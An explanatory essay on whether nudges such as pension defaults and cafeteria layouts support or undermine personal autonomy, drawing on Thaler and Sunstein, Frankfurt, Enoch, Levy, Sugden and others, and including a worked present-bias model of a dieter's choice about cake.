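# When Nudging Supports a Person's Autonomy and When It Undermines It

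## What nudges are and what autonomy can mean

A nudge is a change in how someone presents options that predictably alters what people choose, without removing any option or making it notably costlier. For example, a cafeteria might put fruit at eye level, or an employer might enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they decline. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the word this meaning, and policymakers have since used nudges to raise savings, improve diets and increase the number of organ donors. Most of the ethical worries philosophers have raised about nudging concern autonomy, which means that a person governs her own life by her own values and choices.

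### The definition and two standard examples

Any choice people face is arranged somehow, through its order, wording, layout or what happens if they do nothing. *Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) calls this arrangement choice architecture and the person responsible for it a choice architect, such as a doctor describing treatments to a patient or someone designing a ballot paper. It defines a nudge as any feature of the architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Placing fruit at eye level counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not. Thaler and Sunstein admit in a footnote that ease of avoidance is a matter of degree. Moving sweets to an obscure shelf means the diner needs some mental effort to get them, and the move counts as a nudge only while that effort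 stays small.

Their second test defines a nudge as something that changes the behavior of real people but would not affect the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks. That agent would respond to a tax on sweets but ignore the order of the dishes. The test suggests that nudges work on people through something other than their reasons, and much of the unease about nudging comes from this.

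*Nudge* opens with the example of a school cafeteria. Carolyn, who directs food services for a city's schools, keeps every menu the same and varies only the display. Some schools put the desserts first, some last, and some in a separate line; some have French fries at eye level and others carrot sticks. Consumption of many items rises or falls by as much as 25 percent. Carolyn is invented, so the figure is an illustration, not a measurement. Real effects are often modest, and Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, would count a 10 percent rise in apple consumption as a success. The example matters more for the decision Carolyn faces, since she has to display the food somehow. She could arrange it to make the pupils best off, arrange it at random, copy what they would pick on their own, favour the suppliers who offer the largest bribes, or maximise profit. Even copying the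 pupils' own picks may not be neutral, because what they pick depends on the display, and there may be nothing they would choose "on their own".

At the start of the 2000s, most 401(k) plans, the standard American workplace retirement savings scheme, required new employees to fill in a form to join. Under automatic enrolment, employees receive the same information but join unless they opt out. Only the default changes, meaning the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, cite a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in which initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 percent. Part of the gain comes from employees joining sooner, because most eventually join under either rule when the employer matches contributions.

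Thaler and Sunstein suggest two reasons why defaults stick. Employees may treat the default as somebody's considered view of what suits most people, or they may put off the effort of changing it. Only the employees who take the default as advice are responding to a reason, possibly a good one.

An employer who wanted more saving could use other instruments. Coercion would compel employees to join, on pain of a penalty. An incentive would change the pay-off, for instance through a larger matching contribution. Information would tell employees what a given contribution is likely to yield at retirement and leave the enrolment rule alone. Rational persuasion would put the case for saving to them and let them weigh it. (Boosts, which improve a person's own skill at deciding, are a further alternative.)

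Scholars disagree about whether providing information counts as nudging. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, includes reminders, warnings, disclosure and default rules among his examples of nudges. Schmidt and Engelen exclude the mere provision of information, partly because most people regard nudges as a newer kind of tool and partly because information does not raise the ethical worries that critics have about nudging. Their second reason comes close to making nudges ethically worrying by definition. Sunstein's broader list makes the whole category look harmless, because it includes such things as a text message reminding a heart patient to take his pills. Someone's verdict on nudging may depend a good deal on which of these examples they had in mind.

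### Libertarian paternalism and its promise

Thaler and Sunstein call the policy behind these examples libertarian paternalism. Paternalism means influencing or overriding people's choices for their own good. Their version is libertarian because people can still easily choose otherwise. It is still paternalism because the choice architect steers people towards what she thinks will improve their lives, rather than just carrying out the choice she predicts they would have made. The premise is that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Some nudges, such as an opt-out rule for organ donation, are not paternalistic because they are meant to benefit other people.

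Thaler and Sunstein changed their standard for deciding whether a nudge makes people better off. In their 2003 article they wanted to measure "better off" as "objectively as possible". By 2008 the standard was "better off, as judged by themselves", and that wording has remained in use. Sunstein accepts the charge of paternalism, but he later explained that this standard limits what the paternalist may aim at, so the paternalism concerns people's means and not their ends. He compares this to a GPS device, which gives the driver a better route than she would have found to a destination she has chosen.

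In Sunstein's pension example, a professor named Edna thinks that joining her university's retirement plan would be a terrific idea, but she has not got around to it and feels somewhat embarrassed about that. The university switches to automatic enrolment. Edna does not opt out, and she is very glad.

Edna is an easy case because she held the goal before anyone nudged her. Where people have no settled view, or where the nudge itself produces their approval, the formula gives less guidance, and Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden disagree about how much of it still holds. Even in easy cases the promise is limited, because Sunstein treats people's own judgements as a good, if imperfect, test of their welfare. A person can end up better off by her own judgement and have had very little part in getting there, and whether that matters depends on what autonomy is.

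### What writers on nudging mean by autonomy

In its simplest sense, autonomy means governing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether a person's desires are independent and authentically her own, from freedom, which concerns whether she can act on them without constraint. Philosophical accounts of autonomy therefore tend to require both competence, such as the capacity for rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that the person acts on desires or values that are in some sense her own.

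Autonomy also comes in degrees. *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, by the philosopher David Enoch, describes the ideal as being part-author of one's life story instead of merely its protagonist, and applies it to single decisions as well as whole lives. A smoker who cannot quit may still govern the rest of her life well. Basic autonomy, the status nearly every adult has of being responsible and able to speak for herself, is also different from ideal autonomy, which few people, if any, reach. Placing salad at eye level doesn't take away anyone's basic autonomy, so the debate is about smaller gains and losses in particular choices.

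Some losses of autonomy are easy to recognise. In Enoch's example, an employee's decision to stay in a job is much less autonomous if someone threatens him into staying, or if the employer shuts off his other options or misleads him about them. Manipulation may also reduce autonomy, though Enoch finds this harder to explain. An openly announced pension default involves no threats or lies and leaves employees' other options open. If it reduces their autonomy, it must do so in some subtler sense, and writers on nudging have had several in mind.

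*How autonomy is understood in discussions on the ethics of nudging* (Vugts, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 33 articles and identified 280 considerations about autonomy, which it grouped into three general meanings. Freedom of choice concerns the available options and the environment in which people choose. Agency is a person's capacity to deliberate and to determine what to choose. Self-constitution relates to a person's identity and the goals she has set for herself. A conference abstract with the same findings, *Which conceptualisations of autonomy are addressed in the ethical discussion on nudging*, adds that self-constitution came up less often than the other two. This is a little odd, because nudging's promise to serve people's own goals bears most directly on self-constitution.

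Schmidt and Engelen draw similar distinctions but add a further dimension of autonomy, the absence of domination. A person is dominated when someone else holds unchecked power over her, even if they use it kindly. An employee might have every option open, think clearly and get what she wants, and still be dominated by whoever sets the defaults.

Authors define autonomy and agency differently. *On the Ethics of Public Nudging* (2015) argues that nudging hardly compromises autonomy "properly understood" but does put agency at risk, which it defines as the ability to engage in "creative self-constitution over time". Vugts and colleagues instead treat agency and self-constitution as two separate meanings of autonomy. Apparent disagreements about whether nudging undermines autonomy can therefore be partly about vocabulary.

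### Higher-order preferences

If autonomy includes pursuing one's own goals, we need to know what makes a goal one's own. The most influential answer comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out in 1971 that people have higher-order preferences, which are preferences about their preferences. For example, someone may want a cigarette and also want not to want it.

Frankfurt's best-known illustration is the unwilling addict. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, he has two conflicting desires, to take the drug and not to take it, and he wants the second to be the one that moves him. When he takes the drug anyway, he may say that he is moved by "a force other than his own", as notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt. Frankfurt contrasts him with a second addict, a "wanton", who has the same two desires but no preference about which of them wins. Only the unwilling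 addict acts against his own will, though an observer might see no difference between the two.

In *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, Niker, Felsen and colleagues state the view as a test: a decision is autonomous if the desire behind it coheres with the person's higher-order attitude on the matter. The test appeals to anyone designing a nudge because it offers a way to side with the unwilling addict, by supporting her wish not to be moved by her craving. It offers no such guidance for the wanton, who has no higher-order attitudes to support.

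The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes well-known weaknesses of this test. One is that it is unclear what identifying with a desire means. If it means only acknowledging the desire as part of oneself, an addict can identify with her addiction. If it means approving of the desire, the test is too strict, because people do not fully approve of many traits that are authentically theirs. Another weakness is that upbringing, oppression or manipulation can shape a person's higher-order preferences as easily as her cravings, and those preferences may be mere rationalisations. Checking them against preferences of a still higher order starts a regress. Defenders of the test add conditions on how the person formed her higher-order preferences or reflected on them.

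Niker and colleagues discuss a case that even those repairs do not resolve. Pat is a 70-year-old grandfather who has believed since his youth that children flourish only when their parents are married. His son's children are flourishing even though their parents are not married. Pat's attitudes are consistent with one another and he acquired them legitimately, yet he cannot reconsider this belief in light of the evidence. Niker and colleagues regard him as less than fully autonomous with respect to it. If they are right, a higher-order preference is good but not conclusive evidence of what a person wants, particularly if she formed it long ago and has not reexamined it since.

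### The final say and deep commitments

Enoch's own distinction does not line up with the survey's categories, but it is the most useful one for judging nudges. He introduces it with a story about himself. He keeps to a diet because he wants to stay alive and reasonably healthy, remain part of the lives of the people he loves, and continue his intellectual work. Then a fancy dessert appears and he eats it. Nobody forced him to, but the choice falls short of full autonomy because it conflicts with commitments that run much deeper than his appetite for the dessert. Enoch calls the missing value non-alienation, which means shaping one's life in line with one's deep commitments.

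Now suppose his son, who knows his father's weakness, takes the dessert away. The father's life now fits his commitments better. But if the father insists on having the dessert, the son has overruled him, and the father no longer has the final say. Enoch calls this second value, having the final say, sovereignty.

Each half of the story shows that autonomy requires more than one value. The lapse over the dessert would be fully autonomous if only sovereignty mattered, and the father would have no autonomy-based complaint against his son if only non-alienation did. Enoch traces the distinction to a 2011 bioethics paper by Brudney and Lantos. He prefers to understand deep commitments roughly as Frankfurt does, as commitments that a person's higher-order attitudes endorse, though his argument does not need that account.

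The son's intervention is not a nudge, because it removes an option. Thaler and Sunstein give an example that barely qualifies as one. A cafeteria moves its desserts to a separate place, so diners who want one must get up after the meal to fetch it. Diners who would eat a dessert if it were in front of them, but could resist with a little help, would welcome this. They get much of the benefit of the son's help and keep the final say. This is the best case for nudging on grounds of autonomy, although Enoch argues that something is lost even when a nudge respects both values.

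### The pension default under each meaning

The pension default does very well on freedom of choice, since an employee can leave just by completing a form. Sunstein and Thaler (2003) rest their case on this in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*. In a footnote, they reply to objections from autonomy by taking autonomy "in the form of freedom of choice" and concluding that the right to opt out accommodates it adequately. The default also preserves the employee's sovereignty, at least in the sense that she has the final say, whether or not she uses it.

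The same article contains evidence that points the other way on agency. In the plan that Madrian and Shea studied, the default contribution was 3 percent of pay. A majority of employees stayed at that rate under automatic enrolment, although fewer than 1 percent of those hired earlier had chosen it. Similarly, fewer than 1 percent had previously put all their savings in a money market fund, but a substantial majority did so once that was the default. Some employees may have read the defaults as advice, but it is hard to believe that most of them weighed their circumstances and chose a rate that almost nobody had chosen before.

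Whether automatic enrolment preserves non-alienation depends on the employee. For Edna, it does. Thaler and Sunstein concede that it may harm others, such as those who badly need the cash now. If one of them is enrolled only because she never opted out, she may be saving at the expense of something she cares about more. A third employee might be committed to a comfortable retirement and have meant to save 10 percent, but stay at the default 3 percent for years because the matter seemed settled. The default serves her commitment by getting her into the plan, but frustrates it by keeping her at a lower rate than she intended.

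The employer could change the scores by requiring everyone to choose whether to enrol, since each employee would at least have to face the question. According to Thaler and Sunstein, required choice leads to more enrolment than the opt-in rule but less than automatic enrolment, so the gain in agency may leave some people like Edna outside the plan. It also imposes a decision on employees who would rather not make one. Whether the pension default is good or bad for autonomy therefore depends on the sense of autonomy and on the employee. The question for anyone designing or judging nudges is which ones serve autonomy, in which sense, and with what drawbacks.

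## Whether every nudge costs some autonomy

Some philosophers think every nudge has a drawback for autonomy, even one that leaves all the options open and gets people what they want. They object that a nudge works through something other than the person's own reasoning. If they are right, even Edna lost some autonomy when her university enrolled her in its pension plan, although she was very glad to be enrolled.

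### The objection

The philosopher Luc Bovens made an early version of this objection in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008). He discusses Save More Tomorrow, a savings scheme that asks employees well in advance whether they will put next year's pay rise into their pensions. They are much more willing to agree then than after they have received the rise. Bovens's explanation is that people hate to part with money they already hold and find it easier to be strong-willed about the future than about the present. He finds "something less than fully autonomous" in such choices, because the employee acts on a rule she could not endorse if she noticed it. Few people, for example, would say that money is worth more to them just because they already have it.

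Bovens supports this by pointing to how people react when they learn about such quirks. Car buyers often add an expensive radio to a new car, although they would never spend that much on the same radio if the dealer offered it the next day. Once someone points this out, they try to be more consistent, whether or not they then buy the radio. By contrast, Bovens thinks an addict who changes her habits after learning the death rate from cocaine acts fully autonomously, because the death rate is a reason to stop.

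Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch put the objection in terms of control. Their 2010 article, quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), defines autonomy as the extent to which people "have control over their own evaluations and deliberation". An employer who starts a voluntary pension plan gives her staff an option they lacked, but an employer who picks a default because she knows they will stick to it is pushing them, and what they do then partly reflects her tactics. Hausman and Welch think this can be more insidious than open coercion. They compare a driver who wears a seat belt because the law requires it, and so at least chooses from a reduced set of options, with a television viewer who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The comparison is weaker for influences people can notice, such as where a cafeteria places the salad.

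Jeremy Waldron, who reviewed Sunstein's work for The New York Review of Books in 2014, was more concerned with dignity. He complains, in the extract in The Living Library's *It's All for Your Own Good*, that nudging exploits his deficiencies "in the way one indulges a child". If he always orders the first dish on the menu, a nudger moves the best dish to the top and leaves him with the same bad habit. The New Republic quotes his wish to become "a better chooser" instead. His complaint is mainly about what nudging fails to do, and a nudger could also teach. Bovens raises the more serious possibility that years of nudging might make people less able to run their own lives. He admits that this would be hard to test, because even if paternalistic policies were correlated with irresponsible citizens, either could have caused the other.

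### What a nudge does to a person's reasoning

All these critics assume that nudges bypass reasoning or exploit its defects. Parmer (2023) examines that assumption in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* by separating the stages that lead from a nudge to a choice. People are disposed to make many decisions by heuristics, rules of thumb that use only a few of the available considerations. One is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. For Parmer, a nudge is a feature of a situation that enables one of these dispositions, meaning that it makes the rule possible to use. Something must then trigger the disposition, and the disposition must lead to a choice.

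A cafeteria line with fruit at the start and cake at the end enables satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. Reaching a good enough apple triggers satisficing, and the diner usually takes the apple, but she may want cake badly enough to keep walking.

Parmer uses this account to state the worry about autonomy more exactly. People guide their own actions only if they have a reasonably unified point of view, which requires reasoning well, and the worry is that someone using a shortcut is not reasoning well. Parmer rejects only the last step. Nobody has the time or memory to weigh everything, so good reasoning has to include shortcuts that suit the situation. For instance, when an option has many closely correlated features, counting the good and bad ones can predict its quality better than multiple regression, a standard statistical method.

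The person must also be able to drop the shortcut when she sees a reason to. A diner might suspect that much better food lies further along, or that the cafeteria's owner arranged the line for profit. Parmer knew of no study that directly tested whether such suspicions stop a nudge from working. If they generally don't, the critics have a much stronger case.

Parmer's analysis fits some defaults better than others. Parmer associates defaults with the rule of doing nothing if you lack the information for an informed choice, and an employee who has no idea how much to save could sensibly follow that rule. But Edna already wanted to join the pension plan. Inertia, rather than any reasoning, kept her from filling in the form, and the new default meant she got a pension anyway.

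A nudge may also undermine people's autonomy when they reason well. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts high-profit snacks by the entrance and better ones, at similar prices, by the tills. The grocer is counting on customers to take the first satisfactory snack they see, which is a sensible way to choose. Parmer concludes that the grocer leaves their self-guidance intact but undermines their autonomy in some other respect.

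### The kosher cafeteria

The grocer's nudge serves the grocer, but Enoch wanted to know whether anything is missing when a nudge serves the person being nudged. In his main example, a man keeps kosher and cares deeply about it, but bacon tempts him. The owner of the cafeteria where he has lunch knows that people tend to take food at eye level, so she always puts the bacon higher or lower, and the man does not take it.

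He keeps his sovereignty, since he has the final say and can reach for the bacon just as easily. He also has non-alienation, since he acts in line with his deep commitments. If autonomy consisted only of these two values, he would have lost no autonomy.

Enoch compares this with a day when the bacon is at eye level and the man resists it. On that day, he keeps to his commitments because the decision was his and he made it well. When the owner nudges him, the decision is still his and he still keeps to his commitments, but he no longer keeps to them because of his decision. A full explanation of why he didn't take the bacon has to include what the owner did. Enoch concludes that full autonomy requires both values and this connection between them.

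Enoch compares the man to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke. She falls short of the full achievement, which is hitting the target because of her skill. He takes the example from virtue epistemology, a branch of philosophy in which a person knows something when she reaches the truth because she used her intellectual abilities well. The analogy shows that the structure is familiar, but not whether keeping to one's commitments is like archery, where help spoils the achievement.

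Enoch offers an example for readers who doubt that anything is missing. You know that your partner is more agreeable after a good dinner, so you only bring up holidays then. Even if she will enjoy your destination more than her own choice, a relationship conducted almost entirely this way would fall short of mutual respect for autonomy. That seems right, although some of the discomfort may come from the secrecy, which is absent when a pension default is openly announced.

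### Explanation, intention and degree

Enoch uses "because" to mean that the man's own control explains the outcome. He cannot mean it in a purely causal sense, since many things help to cause the man's resistance on his good day, perhaps including a kind word from a colleague or the temperature of the room, without making the choice any less his. What explains an outcome depends on context. A match normally explains a fire, even though the fire also needs oxygen. But in a chamber that was supposed to contain no oxygen, the faulty seal that let it in explains the fire.

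This is also why Enoch thinks intention matters. Suppose the owner puts the bacon on a low shelf for no particular reason. The shelf has the same effect on the man, but its position usually won't stand out in an explanation of his choice, so he loses little or no autonomy. But what stands out depends on who is asking. A psychologist studying shelf height would mention the shelf in both cases. Enoch thinks only contexts relevant to the man and his autonomy should count, but admits he isn't sure how to specify them.

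Autonomy comes in degrees, so some nudges reduce it more than others. A default that almost nobody leaves explains nearly everything about an employee's savings rate, while a weak default leaves more for her own decision to explain. Cases that mix persuasion with nudging fall in between. Enoch imagines an employer who gives his staff good reasons to save, but gives them in a deep voice because he believes people trust deep voices. By the same measure, a lecturer slightly reduces her students' autonomy when she tells jokes to make the material easier to absorb. Enoch accepts this and concludes that people are often autonomous but rarely fully so.

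Enoch applies the same reasoning to nudges that many people consider harmless. One cafeteria has a sign at the door saying that the salads are at eye level and where to find the fries. A diner who has read it can take more of the credit for choosing a salad, so she loses less autonomy. Still, Enoch thinks she would have been somewhat more autonomous if she had chosen it for good reasons without a nudge. He might leave his own chocolate in the department office to keep it out of reach, but he would have achieved more by keeping it at his desk and eating it in moderation. Bovens similarly says that a dieter who rearranges his own fridge autonomously creates a situation in which he will act non-autonomously.

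Enoch's claim that every effective nudge reduces autonomy to some degree looks weakest for self-nudges. A man who knows that chocolate would tempt him might leave it down the corridor. If he then doesn't eat it, that is because he чose to control his situation a little earlier. Resisting the chocolate at his desk might take more willpower, but it is unclear why it would be more autonomous.

Enoch thinks that a nudge wrongs someone by reducing their autonomy only where the relationship includes a duty not to reduce it in that way and to that extent. Partners in most relationships owe it to each other not to bypass each other's judgement entirely, but they may smile when they propose a holiday. Self-nudges typically wrong nobody, and neither do many nudges that people know about and have agreed to. Even where the duty exists, stronger considerations can override it. This position is sensible,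 but Enoch leaves open how much an employer or a state owes people, which most designers of nudges would need to know.

### Some arrangement is unavoidable

The best-known defence of nudging is that people are never free of such influences. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, and Abstraction*, appeals again to freedom of choice, but adds that people always exercise their agency within some choice architecture. The philosopher Neil Levy applies the argument to food in *The Philosophers' Magazine*. If we refuse to nudge, companies that want to sell junk food will arrange the shelves instead, or the arrangement will be left to chance. Levy says he used to find this argument convincing.

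Hausman and Welch agree with Sunstein that shaping people's choices must be permissible where it is unavoidable, and that a choice is arguably no less a person's own if similar quirks would have affected it anyway. But they add that deliberate shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another". Enoch also agrees that bacon has no naturally correct place in a cafeteria. Sunstein's point therefore shows that a cafeteria cannot be neutral, but critics can still object that someone else's plan now explains what the diner eats.

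The point also covers fewer nudges than it may seem. Anyone serving food has to put it somewhere, but no employer has to run Save More Tomorrow. Even where some rule is necessary, some rules can steer people more strongly than others. Hausman and Welch give the examples of cooling-off periods and requiring people to make a choice, which counteract flaws in decision-making without favouring any option.

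### Whether good nudges give reasons

Levy now rejects a premise that he thinks both sides share, that nudges bypass reasoning. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he argues that well-designed nudges give reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to such reasons. A default, for example, often works as an implicit recommendation, and it is rational to listen to recommendations.

One of Levy's examples is an experiment on lung specialists, who had to decide whether a patient needed a CT scan. When the decision was entirely theirs, 54 percent ordered the scan. When they learned that someone had already ordered it but nobody had carried it out, only 29 percent cancelled it. The researchers attributed the difference to an irrational bias, because they thought only the clinical information should have mattered. Levy replies that another doctor's order is evidence that the patient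 needs a scan. The figures fit both explanations, because a specialist would keep the scan whether deferring to a colleague or simply leaving things alone.

If Levy is right, a bad default resembles a bad argument, and the threat to autonomy may come from refusing to fix it. Parmer is sympathetic but thinks Levy hasn't justified this conclusion. An advertisement full of attractive smokers also makes something salient, but it gives nobody a good reason to smoke. Levy can say that the mechanism misfires in such cases, but Parmer replies that Levy hasn't described the mechanism well enough to show what would count as misfiring.

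Levy's argument also depends on who sets the default and why. An employee who treats a 3 percent contribution rate as advice is reasoning from good evidence only if somebody chose that rate because it suits people like her. Levy accepts that nudgers can give bad reasons. In *Nudges to reason*, an earlier reply to the critic Geoff Keeling, Levy (2017) wrote that what he called nudges to reason may at most threaten autonomy "when used in certain ways and in certain circumstances".

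Levy's argument works better for people who don't know what to do than for people who give in to temptation. The man in Enoch's example who keeps kosher already has a sufficient reason to refuse bacon, so he doesn't need a recommendation. Moving the bacon makes it less tempting but gives him no new reason to refuse it, so Levy's argument does little to answer the example.

### Setting goals and achieving them

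The philosophers Bart Engelen and Thomas Nys think the critics set too high a standard for autonomy. Engelen and Nys use "autonomy" only for the ability to set one's own ends, and "autocracy", a term from Kant, for the ability to achieve them. In their main example, a cafeteria makes its vegetarian dishes more prominent. A weak-willed vegetarian who would otherwise have taken the meat gains autocracy and keeps her autonomy, because she had already set her goal. Most committed meat-eaters still take the meat. An undecided diner may pick the vegetarian dish because of the display, so the nudge might influence her goal itself. Engelen and Nys reply that some display would have influenced it anyway. They also argue that a change in someone's preferences is compatible with her autonomy as long as it stays within the bounds of what she cares about.

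On this account, the man in the kosher cafeteria loses no autonomy. Engelen and Nys explicitly reject the requirement that, to be autonomous, people must do what they want because they want it. Someone with an important job interview has an excellent reason to get out of bed, but she gets up because of an urge to stop the alarm clock. Engelen and Nys don't think this makes her any less autonomous.

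The alarm clock is a good objection to Enoch, but it is narrower than it first appears. She presumably set the alarm herself, so her own earlier decision helps explain why she got up, whereas the man in the cafeteria never asked anyone to move the bacon. The example therefore supports exempting self-nudges, and perhaps nudges people have requested, more strongly than exempting nudges in general.

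Engelen and Nys are less convincing about committed meat-eaters who end up with the vegetarian dish. They consider this unlikely, because nudges are by definition easy to resist and because changes to cafeterias shift only 10 to 15 percent of consumption on average. But an average shift of that size could come from people who were wavering or from people with firm preferences who weren't paying attention. Engelen and Nys also discuss organ donation, where between 5 and 30 percent of people register under opt-in rules and 90 percent or more count as donors under opt-out rules. They say that if such a default overrides people's settled preferences, it is not easy to resist and so is not a proper nudge, but this defends nudging by excluding its most powerful examples.

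### Enoch's hard cases

Enoch raises several objections to his own view. In one, somebody tells the man that the dish he is about to take contains bacon, so he doesn't take it. An explanation of his choice would have to mention the person who told him. By Enoch's test, simply giving the man information would seem to reduce the man's autonomy, which is absurd.

Enoch replies that the information matters to the explanation but the way it was delivered does not. He adds that an informant gives the man material to reason with, whereas a nudger arguably bypasses his reasoning, and he concedes that this is a separate condition from the one he set out to defend. That concession matters more than he suggests, because elsewhere he calls it strictly irrelevant whether a nudge exploits a flaw in someone's reasoning. His ground is that a nudge can break the connection even when the person reasons extremely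 well. If bypassing is irrelevant, he can't exempt information for not bypassing reasoning, and if it is relevant, a default that works as honest advice may be exempt too, as Levy would say. It seems more defensible to claim that a nudge reduces autonomy to the extent that it works through something the person would not count as a reason. This is close to Bovens's original claim, and it applies to most nudges but not all.

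A second difficulty is that if unaided resistance is more autonomous, the owner could apparently do the man a favour by putting the bacon right in front of him. Enoch answers that people often should not aim at autonomy directly, because it comes as a by-product of pursuing other things. He also points out that all challenges raise the same puzzle, that people sometimes have reason to set one another challenges, and that other reasons can outweigh this one. The last answer is the most helpful, because the reasons for moving the bacon include the man's own commitment to keeping kosher, which is also part of his autonomy. He might reasonably give up some credit for resisting in return for keeping that commitment.

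Finally, some nudges concern things nobody cares about, such as which of two similar brands of chocolate to buy. The customer has no deep commitment for the nudge to disconnect from her choice. Enoch says the nudge would have broken that connection if she had cared, but allows that the autonomy lost in trivial matters may sometimes have no value. So even if every nudge reduces autonomy, many of the losses may not be worth worrying about.

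### What a designer can take from the dispute

On Enoch's account, the stronger a nudge's effect, the more autonomy people lose. A designer needs to recognise this even if she leaves open whether the loss is ever exactly zero. If almost nobody opts out of a pension default, that may be excellent for enrolment, but it is also a sign that the default, rather than people's own judgment, is determining whether they enrol.

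Whether a nudge is justified depends largely on why people are failing to choose well. If they lack knowledge, the person designing the nudge can give them the information or set a default that a competent adviser would recommend to them. If they are undecided, the nudge may determine what they choose, and their not objecting is a poor justification. The case for nudging is much stronger when people already have a goal but keep failing to act on it. They lose a little autonomy but gain something they value, and they lose even less if they set up the nudge or ask for it.

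She can also check whether people can go against the nudge when they have reason to, which Parmer says is an open empirical question. An employer could compare how often employees with expensive debts leave the pension plan with how often other employees do. If those with debts are just as likely to stay in, the default may well be overriding their reasons to leave. The owner of the kosher cafeteria faces a similar risk, since her customer may have stopped keeping kosher without telling her.

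## Working out what a person wants when their goals conflict

Moving the bacon helps the man in the kosher cafeteria only if he still wants to keep kosher. So anyone who wants a nudge to serve a person's goals has to learn those goals first. With a heart patient who wants to take his pills but forgets, one question may be enough. Learning a person's goals takes more work when she seems to want two things she cannot both have.

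### Four explanations for one slice of cake

Suppose a woman tells a friend in January that she wants to stop eating cake at work, and in March the friend sees her take a slice. This may be weakness of will, where she still wants to give up cake even as she eats it. She may have changed her mind in February, when she decided the plan was making her miserable. Or it might be a colleague's birthday, and she cares both about her health and about joining in. Finally, she may never have worked out how much her health matters to her compared with the pleasure of eating cake, in which case she may not yet have an overall preference.

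The friend sees the same slice of cake each time, but hiding the cake would have different effects. If the woman is weak-willed, it would help her do what she wants. If she has changed her mind, it would hold her to a plan she has dropped. At the birthday party, it would help her health but hurt her friendships. If she has no settled preference, it might make the choice for her. The explanations can overlap, since someone who keeps failing to give up cake may gradually stop wanting to give it up.

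Higher-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own desires, help with only some of these conflicts. The weak-willed woman would rather not want the cake, so the friend knows which desire to support. But at the party she may be glad to have both desires, and then her higher-order preferences don't help the friend choose between them.

### Present bias in numbers

Economists often describe weakness of will as present bias, meaning that people give extra weight to whatever happens right now. In the standard model, the value a person places on an option at the moment of judging it is

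Value now = u(0) + β × [δu(1) + δ²u(2) + δ³u(3) + …]

Here u(t) is how good or bad the consequences are t periods from now. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which gives consequences a little less weight with each period of delay. The factor β reduces the weight of all future consequences by the same proportion, and a person with β = 1 has no present bias.

Let β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so that the future counts for half and it makes no difference how distant it is. A slice of cake gives 6 units of pleasure when the woman eats it and costs her 10 units of health later. Not eating it is worth 0. A week ahead, both the pleasure and the cost are in the future, so the cake is worth

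0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2

and she plans to refuse it. At the table, the pleasure is immediate and only the cost is still in the future. The cake is now worth

6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1

and she eats it. She has learned nothing new about cake or about her health. With a later cost of 10, she will plan to refuse and then give in whenever the pleasure is worth between 5 and 10. Below 5 she refuses both times, and above 10 she accepts both times.

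A small nudge can be enough to change her choice. If the cafeteria moves its cakes to a separate counter, the walk adds an immediate inconvenience of 2 units. At the table the cake is now worth 6 − 2 − 5 = −1, so she skips it, as she had planned. Someone who gets 12 units of pleasure from cake would still make the walk.

A change of mind looks different in the model. If the woman has come to enjoy cake more, and it now gives her 12 units, eating it is worth +1 a week ahead and +7 at the table. She favours eating it at both times, so there is no weakness of will to correct. But a friend who knows only about her plan in January and the slice she ate in March can't tell whether she has come to enjoy cake more or gave in to present bias.

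The model describes the reversal but doesn't establish which judgement should have authority. Favouring the earlier one because it discounts the pleasure and the harm equally requires assuming that a person ought to treat all moments alike. That is a claim about how to live, which the arithmetic can't establish. The woman at the table could defend her later judgement on the grounds that she made it when she could smell the cake.

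Choices made in advance can also be influenced by how a person feels at the time. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars. Their hunger that day was a poor reason for a choice about the following week, but the difference between the groups doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar was the right choice.

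### Two readings of "as judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's standard is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". When a person's judgements conflict, applying this standard depends on which judgements count. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that *Nudge* switches between two readings of "as judged by themselves".

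On one reading, a person's own judgement is what she would choose if she were fully informed and made no errors, which economists call her latent preferences. Sugden objects that nobody has supplied an independent way to tell which choices are errors. His example is the discussion of obesity in *Nudge*, which infers from the harm obesity does that most overweight Americans must be choosing badly, without identifying any particular mistake in how they reason about food. Sugden calls this "straightforwardly paternalistic", since someone else is judging what is good for them. He argues only that appealing to people's own judgement doesn't make such paternalism milder, not that the paternalism is wrong.

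The other reading covers people who admit to weakness of will. Thaler once put out a bowl of cashew nuts before a dinner party, saw his guests filling up on them, and took the bowl to the kitchen. The guests thanked him. Sugden accepts that they wanted the outcome Thaler nudged them towards, because they were tempted by the nuts and wished to resist. Sugden says much the same about Tom, a dieter who goes to a business dinner intending to have one glass of wine and no dessert, but then has more wine and a crème brûlée. Tom might well want help, at least if he knew beforehand that he might give in.

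But many of the people *Nudge* hopes to help are not like Tom. One man in the book, whom Sugden calls Bill, eats a high-fat diet for years without any warning signs until he has a heart attack. Bill thought he was eating sensibly, so he wasn't acting against his best judgement. Sugden concludes that nobody is entitled to say Bill wanted a nudge towards eating less fat.

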